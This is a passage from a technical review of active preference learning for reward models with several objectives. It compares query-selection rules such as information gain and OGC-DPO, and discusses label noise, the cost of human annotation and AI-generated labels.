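Let $\bar p$ be the chance that the person picks the first clip, averaged over all the candidate weightings. If the person picks it, the answer removes $1-\bar p$. If the person picks the second clip, the answer removes $\bar p$. The expected volume removed is therefore

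$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\bar p\,(1-\bar p),$$

which is largest when $\bar p = 0.5$. For a choice between two clips, then, volume removal puts pairs in the same order as the entropy rule and has the same weakness. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the same clip twice is an optimal query under this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck on some other, more useful pair before it finds this one.

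Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb E_{\mathbf w}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \mathbf w)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the program's prediction. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the program knew the person's weights, so it measures how hard the question is for the person. The best questions are ones the program can't predict but the person can answer easily.

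Suppose the person's speed weight is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely. The table compares three pairs, including the earlier clips A and B.

| Difference (speed, safety) | Chance of picking the first clip at each weight | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the same clip twice | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (2, −1), clips A and B | 0.40, 0.62, 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
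| (4, −4), a sharp trade-off | 0.08, 0.50, 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Volume removal ranks the useless pair above A and B and ties it with the sharp trade-off. Information gain ranks the sharp trade-off well above the rest. With several objectives, the pairs most informative for learning the weights are therefore those in which each clip is much better than the other on at least one objective.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each task had 15 questions from each rule in a random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study shows that information gain is better than volume removal. It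 didn't include random pairs, so it doesn't show that information gain needs fewer labels than uniform sampling.

In the same paper, the designer can subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its cost. One of the cost formulas favours pairs that differ mainly on one feature, because people may find them easier to interpret. That formula would be a poor choice for learning a trade-off. If the first clip scores 2 higher on speed and the same on safety, everyone with non-negative weights should favour it, and the information gain in the example above is only 0.03 bits.

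### Choosing the objective as well as the pair

These rules choose a pair but not which objective to ask about, and a pair can be hard to judge on one objective and easy on another. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate query that requires one label. Its method, OGC-DPO, is for language models, so each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt.

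The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model called the reference.

The change in the two responses' probabilities since training began implies a preference. For a pair $z$ of responses A and B, let $\Delta\log\pi(z)$ be the log-probability of A minus that of B. The policy's preference for A is then

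$$q(z) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta\log\pi_\theta(z) - \Delta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the change in log-probability playing the part of the reward.

To decide what to ask, the program has to guess the answers. For each objective $k$, it trains a small add-on to the language model on that objective's labels so far. This estimator gives a probability $p_k(z)$ that the overseer will pick A on that objective. If the estimate is right, the average DPO gradient from asking the question is

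$$\big(q(z) - p_k(z)\big)\,\mathbf h(z).$$

The label would move the policy's parameters in the direction $\mathbf h(z)$, which is the same for every objective. Only the residual, $q - p_k$, depends on the objective.

Suppose the policy gives response A a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and the estimators estimate the chance of picking A at 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The residuals have sizes 0.3 and 0.2, so a label on helpfulness should move the policy more. If the helpfulness estimate were also 0.5, its residual would be zero. The entropy rule would give that question its highest score, but OGC-DPO would skip it because the updates from its possible answers would cancel out on average.

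Ranking queries by the residual alone would select many near-duplicates. OGC-DPO therefore keeps a coverage matrix $V_k$ for each objective, which records the directions that objective's earlier labels have already covered. Let $\boldsymbol\phi(z)$ be a compressed version of $\mathbf h(z)$, rescaled to length one. The score of a query is

$$u_k(z) = |q(z)-p_k(z)|\,\sqrt{\boldsymbol\phi(z)^\top V_k^{-1}\boldsymbol\phi(z)}, \qquad V_k = \lambda I + \sum (q-p_k)^2\,\boldsymbol\phi\boldsymbol\phi^\top,$$

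where the sum runs over the queries already chosen for objective $k$, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. Selection is greedy. The program takes the query with the highest score, updates that objective's coverage matrix, recalculates the scores and repeats until it has used up the round's labels.

In the example, the helpfulness question starts with a score of 0.3 and the harmlessness question with 0.2. If the pool contains many almost identical pairs, then after $n$ helpfulness queries in the same direction, the next one scores $0.3/\sqrt{1+0.09n}$. This falls below 0.2 at $n = 14$, so the program selects fourteen helpfulness queries before it selects a harmlessness query. A pair that would move the policy in a new direction would be chosen sooner.

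Vu and colleagues show that each greedy step adds as much as possible to a standard measure of coverage. By a known theorem, this guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage gain available in a round. But good coverage doesn't guarantee a good policy. The scores also depend on how accurate the estimators are. If an estimator wrongly agrees with the policy about some kind of response, the program gives those questions low scores, and the mistake may go unnoticed for a while.

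### What 1,800 labels achieved

Vu and colleagues trained three open language models on three datasets with two, four and five objectives. In each of six rounds, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs. The program then chose 300 queries per round, for a total of 1,800 labels over the six rounds. It chose the first round's queries at random because the estimators had no data yet. The random baseline drew combinations of pair and objective uniformly in every round.

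The table shows the average reward on new prompts, with random selection first and OGC-DPO second.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF (2 objectives) | UltraFeedback (4 objectives) | HelpSteer (5 objectives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 → 10.72 | 79.69 → 80.01 | 69.46 → 69.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 → 8.71 | 78.05 → 78.70 | 69.38 → 69.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 → 9.66 | 75.22 → 75.46 | 67.86 → 67.97 |

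OGC-DPO did better in every comparison, but the clearest gains are on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. With Llama on that dataset, the reward on the weaker objective also rose from 3.79 to 7.66. On HelpSteer, the margins are close to the noise. For Qwen, the gain of 0.09 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, about 0.15. These deviations come from three evaluation seeds, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

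Two other active methods, ActiveDPO and APO, scored below random selection on PKU-SafeRLHF with all three models. They choose whole pairs and collect a label on every objective for each, so 300 labels covered only 150 pairs. Random selection spread the same number of labels over more pairs. Choosing pairs carefully can therefore do worse than choosing at random if each chosen pair must be labeled on every objective.

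Existing reward models, not people, provided the preference labels in these experiments, and the same reward models scored the trained policies. As a separate check, GPT-4o compared the trained policies' responses with those of the initial policies. OGC-DPO had the highest win rate in six of the nine settings.

The small gains on two datasets may be due to how the researchers generated the labels. They sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, using the reward models' raw scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, scores for the same prompt can differ by ten points or more, so the better response nearly always wins. On the other two datasets, the raw scores lie roughly between 0 and 1 (the table multiplies them by 100). In one HelpSteer example, the response that follows the requested format scores 0.0195 higher on correctness than the other, which gives it a 50.5% chance of winning. In an UltraFeedback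 example, a response stating that a banana is clothing scores 0.21 on truthfulness and a correct one scores 0.88, so the correct one would win only 66% of the time.

If these examples are typical, many of the labels were close to random, and no selection rule could have gained much from them. In that case, the HelpSteer results are weak evidence about whether active choice works with five objectives. A simple check would be to rescale the rewards so that labels are equally reliable on all three datasets.

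### Pairs on which the objectives conflict

Vu and colleagues found that excluding pairs on which the objectives disagree, and filling the budget with other pairs, lowered the average reward in all nine settings, most sharply on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen and Llama. Some researchers remove such pairs because they think contradictory labels confuse training, but this result supports the view of Drago and colleagues that conflicts between objectives are worth learning from.

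OGC-DPO selects many conflicting pairs without a special rule for them. In the worked example, the two estimates are 0.8 and 0.3. Whatever the policy's preference, it differs from at least one of them by 0.25 or more, so at least one question has a sizeable residual. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the selected pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

Some of these conflicts are more useful than others. Vu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with a phishing website. One response refuses but offers guidance on building a legitimate site, and the other only refuses. The first scores 16.87 higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness, so the pair shows the policy how to gain a lot on one objective for a smaller loss on the other. In another example, two refusals end with the same sentence and differ by 0.25 on helpfulness and 2.69 on harmlessness, so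 the policy can learn little from them about the trade-off, even though the objectives disagree.

The residual could also make the program keep querying a conflict after the policy has reached a sensible compromise. In the worked example, a policy preference of 0.55 is 0.25 away from both estimates, so each question still has a residual of 0.25, even though the expected updates from the two labels cancel when their weights are equal. Only the coverage matrix would eventually make the program choose other pairs. In the experiment, removing every conflicting pair was harmful, but some of the conflicting queries may still have been wasted.

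### Where random selection did almost as well

Adikari and colleagues tested query selection for LEMUR on MO-Cheetah. In each session, their program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those with the highest entropy. The agent did consistently but only slightly better than with uniform sampling.

The test may even have made the entropy rule look better than it would with human overseers. A person shown a near tie would often guess, but by default LEMUR's scripted overseers never err, so the model can learn from their answers exactly where the boundary lies. On the other hand, the program could choose only the pair. LEMUR draws the query weight separately, so a pair whose answer is uncertain at one weighting could be shown at another where the answer is obvious.

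*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) provides a more detailed test, though with only one objective. Good active learning depends on estimating the reward model's uncertainty, and training many large networks to do this is slow. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the changes in a network to 200 directions. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions in this smaller space and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The program can then draw 100 plausible reward models from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of each pair.

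They compared it with four other ways of representing uncertainty, on 12 simulated tasks with 12 random seeds each. Every method started with 8 labelled pairs and then chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A scripted overseer gave the answers, roughly 5–15% of which were wrong. The table shows how much better each method predicted unseen answers over the course of training when it chose pairs by information gain rather than at random.

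| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling many versions of the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble, but Zhou and Biyik conclude that their own method, PreferenceEKF, did no better with it than with random pairs. PreferenceEKF with active selection was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble with active selection, and with random pairs it would still have been about 0.04 ahead. Improving how the method learns from each answer therefore helped more than choosing better questions.

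Among the selection rules, information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. With disagreement or entropy, the two strongest methods did no better than with random pairs. LEMUR's test used entropy, so a better rule might improve on its modest gain.

When Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted the answers well, and active selection never beat random selection. They suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. If so, the predicted preference for a pair on which fast and cautious drivers disagree will stay near 50% however many people answer, and the entropy rule will keep selecting that pair. Knowing who answered, or which weighting or objective the question was about, should reduce this problem.

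Another negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AMPLe's), which compared active and random selection for DPO on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate and made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It did help when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges. The model's average score on general ability tests stayed level with active selection but fell by 9.55 points with random pairs, because some of those runs collapsed.

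The rule in that study first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which are the pairs the policy already ranks most confidently. OGC-DPO, by contrast, would choose such a pair only if one of its estimators ranked the two responses in the opposite order.

### Better predictions and better policies

A rule for choosing pairs can improve the reward model without improving the agent's behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on fixed datasets of past behaviour, using the reward models from all five methods. The policies performed about equally well, even though the reward models differed in how well they predicted answers to comparisons. The fixed datasets may have limited how much a better reward model could help.

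*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap in medicine, where a treatment can improve one outcome and worsen another. Clinical experts compare possible sets of outcomes, and their time is expensive. The method picks the comparison that most reduces uncertainty about the treatment's effect and about which treatment policy is best, rather than the one that would reveal most about the experts' preferences.

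For example, if a user's speed weight is known to be between 0.6 and 0.9, the fast policy described earlier is certain to beat the safe one. Ordinary information gain would still favour questions that narrow the range, while a rule that selects only questions that could change the choice of policy would end the questioning.

### What could explain the difference

OGC-DPO's clear gain on PKU-SafeRLHF and the weak results elsewhere have several possible explanations.

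One explanation is that choosing the objective matters more than choosing the pair. OGC-DPO could request labels where the policy conflicted most with an objective, which neither LEMUR's sampler nor the methods in the single-objective studies could do. The poor results of ActiveDPO and APO fit this explanation, since they had to label every objective, but they also used fewer pairs and scored them differently.

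Scarce labels are another possible explanation. OGC-DPO had 1,800 labels for a large language model, while LEMUR's default is 3,900 per overseer for a simulated robot with two objectives. With as many labels as LEMUR has, uniform sampling may cover everything needed to train the reward model. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing from active selection even with only 60 queries.

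The pool of candidates also matters. LEMUR's exploration stage makes even its random pairs varied. *Random Is Hard to Beat* similarly argues that a language model's own responses provide a rich pool without extra effort. A rule that fills a large batch with the most uncertain pairs may choose many similar ones. OGC-DPO's coverage matrix guards against this, and Zhou and Biyik avoid it by choosing one pair at a time.

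Large savings reported for a whole system don't show how much the choice of comparisons contributed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Their system chose informative comparisons, but it also updated the language model as labels arrived and changed the training signal, whereas the system it matched learned from a fixed dataset. The choice of comparisons might account for most of the tenfold saving or very little of it.

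To find out whether the gain comes from the pair or the objective, researchers could run four versions of OGC-DPO with the same number of labels:

| | Random objective | Objective with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| **Random pair** | the existing random baseline | new |
| **Pair with the highest score** | new | OGC-DPO |

If the choice of objective matters more than the choice of pair, random pairs with a well-chosen objective should achieve most of the gain. If the choice of pair matters more, high-scoring pairs with a random objective should. Repeating all four versions with a few hundred labels and with several thousand would show whether the advantage disappears once labels are plentiful. The researchers would need to repeat the training, not just the evaluation, and judge the final policies as well as the predictions.

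The same design would work for LEMUR or Pb-MORL, with the stated weighting in place of the objective. The program would score each combination of pair and weighting, and would tend to select weightings near the point where the predicted answer switches. People answer least reliably near that point, so a test of this design should use a scripted overseer that makes more mistakes on close pairs.

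## Whether people can give these answers, and what it costs them

A script applies a safety weight of 0.7 the same way at the first query and the three-thousandth. People may not, which matters most for Pb-MORL because it separates the objectives only by how the answers change when the stated weights change. If people respond to the weights less than a script does, the method learns the wrong rewards, and collecting more labels doesn't correct them.

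### If people don't use the weights

In the earlier example, clip A is ahead of clip B by 2 on speed and behind by 1 on safety. Suppose an overseer finds the stated weights hard to use and always gives their own opinion instead, which weights speed and safety equally. The log-odds of A are then 0.5 under every stated weighting. The only reward differences that fit these answers are 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on safety, so in the fitted model A is both faster and safer. Both learned rewards now match the overseer's overall opinion, so a user who later moves the weight from speed to safety will get the same behaviour as before.

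People are more likely to adjust partway to the stated weights. Suppose the overseer moves only halfway from their own weighting to the stated one, treating a speed weight of 0.8 as 0.65 and 0.2 as 0.35. The log-odds become 0.95 and 0.05, and the fitted difference is (1.25, −0.25) instead of (2, −1). The signs are right, but the conflict between speed and safety looks much milder than it is. A user who puts all the weight on speed gets the policy meant for a speed weight of 0.75.

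A test on held-out labels from the same overseer wouldn't reveal either problem, because the fitted model predicts that overseer's answers well. A better check is to count how often the overseer switches clips as the speed weight rises, since with two objectives a consistent overseer switches at most once. Someone who answers at random under ten weightings would pass this check about 2% of the time. Someone who ignores the weights always passes because they never switch, so the check also needs pairs with a sharp trade-off, where the answer should switch at some weighting.

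The weightings in such a test should be far apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of picking A is 40% at a speed weight of 0.2 and 80% at 0.8. About 20 answers at each weighting would usually be enough to detect that change. Two of LEMUR's query weights typically differ by much less, for example 0.57 and 0.66. Between those, the chance rises only from 67% to 73%, and detecting the change would take about a thousand answers at each weighting.

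### Trials with people

Adikari and colleagues replaced LEMUR's scripted overseers with two of the paper's authors. One was told to prefer fast forward running, the other calm, low-effort motion. Both watched the same pairs of 50-step clips of the simulated running robot, which looped side by side in a browser. They could pick a clip, call the two equal or skip a pair they couldn't compare. Each gave 200 answers in under 30 minutes, an average of less than nine seconds per answer.

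An agent that learned only from the first overseer took long, bounding strides. One that learned only from the second moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR learned from both, and the researchers judged that its policy balanced the two. The comparison is qualitative, but it suggests that a person can noticeably change a robot's gait with 200 answers.

But each overseer's goal was close to a single quality, so neither had to balance speed against effort. The trial is therefore better evidence for asking people about one objective at a time than for asking them to weigh several. The paper doesn't report how often the overseers disagreed or skipped a pair. Adikari and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept, since both overseers knew the task and the method, and recommend a larger study with independent participants.

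Hwang and colleagues asked users to imagine a situation and answer accordingly. In one situation, a robot has to find an object at midnight without waking a sleeping child. In another, the user is late for an important meeting. This is close to what Pb-MORL requires, because users answer for somebody whose priorities are described to them, but in this study the description is in words.

The researchers tested the fitted weights by showing participants a situation and two robot runs. One run used the weights fitted for that situation, and the other used weights fitted for a different one. The win rate is how often participants picked the run with the matching weights, so guessing would give 50%.

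| What the weights came from | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 25 comparisons of two groups of two runs | 65.0% |
| One sentence, which ChatGPT turned into weights | 60.0% |
| 10 comparisons of two groups of five runs | 58.8% |
| One demonstration | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of two single runs | 55.2% |

Hwang and colleagues describe the best result as a 17.8% improvement over ordinary pairs, but that figure is relative, and the absolute gain is 9.8 percentage points. They don't state how many people took part, which matters because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 100 judgements per method but almost certainly not with 1,000. Grouping also saved less effort than you would expect from the number of answers, because users watched 100 runs either way.

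The best method is only 15 points above guessing. The study didn't include runs with the weights that experts chose, so it is hard to tell whether the fitted weights were poor or the robot's runs looked much alike under any weights.

Neither trial asked overseers to apply a numerical weighting, and Mu and colleagues used only a script. These experiments therefore don't show whether independent people can answer the question Pb-MORL relies on.

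### Do scripts predict what happens with people?

Researchers have compared human and scripted labels more often for a single objective. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested several methods on both, using a script that always picks the segment with the larger total reward. With scripted labels, the paper's own method and the PT+IQL baseline performed about as well as they had with human labels, but the PT+CQL baseline performed much worse. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

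Surprisingly, perfectly consistent answers did more harm than human ones. One possible reason is that people judge a clip partly by whether the robot is making progress, which may be a more useful training signal than the task's own reward. A researcher who tested PT+CQL only with scripted answers would have underestimated it. The paper's own method had the best average with both scripted and human answers, though the gaps between methods changed.

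Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tests with real human feedback are essential. They cite work by Metcalf and colleagues, who found that preference-learning algorithms behaved differently with simulated feedback than with human feedback.

Crowdworkers' labels have produced mixed results. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) used them to train agents on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour on simulated tasks. In most environments, these agents did about as well as agents trained on scripted labels. But all five methods that Zhou and Biyik tested predicted crowdworkers' answers on D4RL tasks poorly. Choosing pairs actively had clearly helped three of the methods with scripted labels, but it helped none of them with crowdworkers' labels.

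These results are compatible because they measure different things. If workers give the expected answer 70% of the time, even a perfect model can't predict single answers more accurately than that, but its errors may average out over a whole dataset and leave a usable reward. The policy scores are also a lenient test of the labels. As Zhou and Biyik point out, an algorithm that trains on recordings of expert behaviour mostly imitates the expert, so its policy depends little on the reward. Good policies on D4RL therefore don't show that the labels were good, let alone that crowdworkers could supply the finer information needed to separate several objectives.

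Agreement rates give a rough idea of how noisy human labels are. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 61.7% of overall preference comparisons. If every question had one right answer and workers made independent mistakes, each worker would have been wrong about 19% of the time on helpfulness and 26% on overall preference. The true error rates are probably lower, especially for overall preference, where some disagreement comes from workers' different priorities.

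Even so, these figures exceed 15%, the highest share of flipped labels at which Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR, and Pb-MORL's performance had already dropped within that range. Judging which robot moves faster may be easier than judging which paragraph is more helpful, so the rates might not apply to clips. Measuring the rates for clips would take little extra work. In LEMUR's trial, for example, the same person could have answered 30 of the pairs twice.

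### From labels to hours

At nine seconds an answer, the label counts from the scripted experiments become the following amounts of human work:

| Labels | Time at nine seconds each |
|---|---|
| LEMUR, smallest budget tested with scripts (260 per overseer) | 39 minutes per overseer |
| Pb-MORL, one session (3,000) | 7.5 hours |
| LEMUR, default on MO-Cheetah (3,900 per overseer) | 9.75 hours per overseer |
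| Pb-MORL, ten sessions (30,000) | 75 hours |

Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered each comparison in three to five seconds. At that pace, a Pb-MORL session would shorten to 2.5–4.2 hours. Several people could share the work, but they would have to agree on what the weights mean.

The overseer can also watch a pair once and answer all ten of Pb-MORL's questions about it. Torne and colleagues timed this approach with named qualities. A single overall choice took about 1.85 times as long as each of these labels, because the time spent watching the videos was spread over several labels. With about five labels per pair, as in their toast task, labeling a pair took about 2.7 times as long as answering one overall question.

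If a judgement on one quality takes as long as an overall judgement, these figures imply that watching takes about 57% of the time for a single answer. Of LEMUR's nine seconds, about 5.2 would be spent watching and 3.8 answering. Watching a pair once and giving ten answers about it would then take 43 seconds. A full session of 300 pairs would take 3.6 hours, instead of 7.5 hours at nine seconds per answer.

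However, a weighted question probably takes longer to answer, because a person has to judge how large each difference is as well as which clip is better. If each weighted answer takes 8.5 seconds after watching, the session is back to 7.5 hours, and at 15 seconds it lasts almost 13 hours.

Asking all ten questions in a row may also make the overseer's answers look more consistent than their judgement is, because someone who has just picked A at a speed weight of 0.4 can pick it again at 0.5 without thinking. Shuffling the questions would prevent this, but the overseer would then have to watch each pair ten times.

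Besides answering questions, the overseer has to be available whenever the agent needs labels. Each of LEMUR's eight sessions took less than four minutes, and the agent then trained for 60,000 steps. If the trial ran at the speed of the paper's other experiments, which take three to five hours on average, each wait lasted about 15 to 25 minutes. The overseers would then have had to stay available for two to three hours to give half an hour of answers. Such short sessions also can't show how the quality of answers changes when a person answers 3,000 questions in a day.

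### Words in place of numbers

People rarely describe their priorities as decimals, so a designer could let them use ordinary language. Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT definitions of the robot's five objectives and a sentence from the user, and asked it to weight each one. In one of their worked examples, a child is asleep, and the weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.1 for each of the other objectives.

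This method required by far the least effort from the user, who watched no runs, and its 60.0% win rate was second only to that of the best group comparisons. But its weights matched the experts' poorly, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.61 depending on the prompt, when equal weights would always score at least 0.45. The best prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples, and adding six examples from human experts lowered the similarity from 0.61 to 0.48.

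A sentence from the user may be enough to identify which objective matters most, which is often what people notice in a robot's behaviour, but not how much of the others to give up for it. The language model and whoever wrote the prompt have to supply that trade-off. Hwang and colleagues' prompt asked for "spiked" weights, with far more on the most important objective than on the least important. A user who only mildly prefers quiet would probably get the same cautious robot as a user with a newborn baby.

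The method also requires existing reward functions, because a sentence can supply weights but not rewards. To learn the rewards, a designer could put words into the query and ask which clip is better for "someone who cares mostly about safety". The designer would still have to assign each phrase a number for the likelihood formula. If the designer assigns 0.8 but overseers take the phrase to mean 0.65, the fitted conflict will be too mild, as it was for the overseer who moved only halfway.

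Users can avoid this problem if they later choose from the same phrases. With two objectives and two phrases, the fitted rewards reproduce what the overseers meant by each phrase, whatever numbers the designer attached. But users can rely only on the trade-offs that have a phrase, with no guarantee about settings between them. Users and overseers must also understand the phrases in the same way.

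### One quality at a time

Questions about named qualities avoid weights altogether, and they took less of the annotators' time on two tasks tested by Torne and colleagues. On the toast task, the team compared its method with overall preferences using similar numbers of labels, about 1,477 judgements of single qualities and 1,492 overall choices. At the measured speeds, the overall choices took nearly twice as long, yet the robot that learned from them succeeded in 10% of its attempts, compared with 70% for the one that learned from named qualities. On the shorts-folding task, the team also spent more time collecting overall preferences than judgements of separate qualities.

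The evidence about the annotators is limited. Torne and colleagues don't state how many annotators they used or how often the annotators agreed. Their list of contributions credits three of them with work on the real-robot experiments that included collecting preferences, so some of the annotators may have been insiders, as in LEMUR's trial.

Annotators in the toast task chose which qualities to compare, and the 41 names they used fall into six topics. Quality of plating (288 mentions), hygiene (284) and speed (283) each had nearly as many mentions as there were pairs, but together they account for only 59% of all mentions. A fixed list of those three would have missed the rest, including smoothness of motion and damage to the toast, which Torne and colleagues also used to train the policy.

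On the shorts-folding task, the annotators' standards changed as the robot improved. At first, they mainly judged whether the robot made each fold. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and to the alignment of the finished garment. If they had answered a single overall question, their early and late answers would have followed different standards, with no record of the change. When each question names a quality, there is a record of which one each answer was about, although two people may still disagree about what counts as a wrinkle.

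Someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for hygiene, but this may be easier to do by looking at a few trained policies than by answering 3,000 separate questions.

### Labels that cost people nothing

A designer can also reduce the burden by getting some labels without asking anyone. Muslimani and Taylor collect 50,000 steps of random behaviour and give every step the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these steps before the first query, so people don't have to teach it that random behaviour is bad. With scripted overseers, this significantly improved either learning speed or the final result in 23 of 36 experiments, and never significantly hurt either one. They also report success with human overseers in a 16-person study.

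The idea can go wrong when there are several objectives, because behaviour that is poor overall can be good on one of them. For example, a car that hardly moves is slow but very safe. If the designer gave its steps the lowest score for safety as well as speed, the model would initially rate standing still as dangerous. The designer could apply the low scores only to speed, but would then have to know in advance which objectives random behaviour fails on.

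An AI model can replace the overseer more completely. *VLP* (2025) trained a model on video and language to judge which of two clips of a robot better follows a written instruction. It then trained robot policies on 100 of the model's labels per task. With two of the three learning algorithms tested, these policies did about as well as policies trained on scripted labels, and sometimes better.

This comparison is with a script rather than with people, so it doesn't show that the model's judgements match human ones. AI labels also save little time here, since a person could give 100 answers in 15 minutes at LEMUR's pace. They would save much more with methods like Pb-MORL, where a session needs 3,000 answers.

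Whether an AI labeller can replace a person depends on the question. If the question is which of two clips shows the faster robot, a designer can check a sample of the AI's answers against measured speeds. How much speed a passenger would give up for a smoother ride, however, depends on the passenger. An AI model can answer that question 3,000 times without fatigue, but if it trades speed for smoothness at a different rate than the passenger would, it will repeat the same error in every session. Only the passenger's answers can show whether the rates differ.
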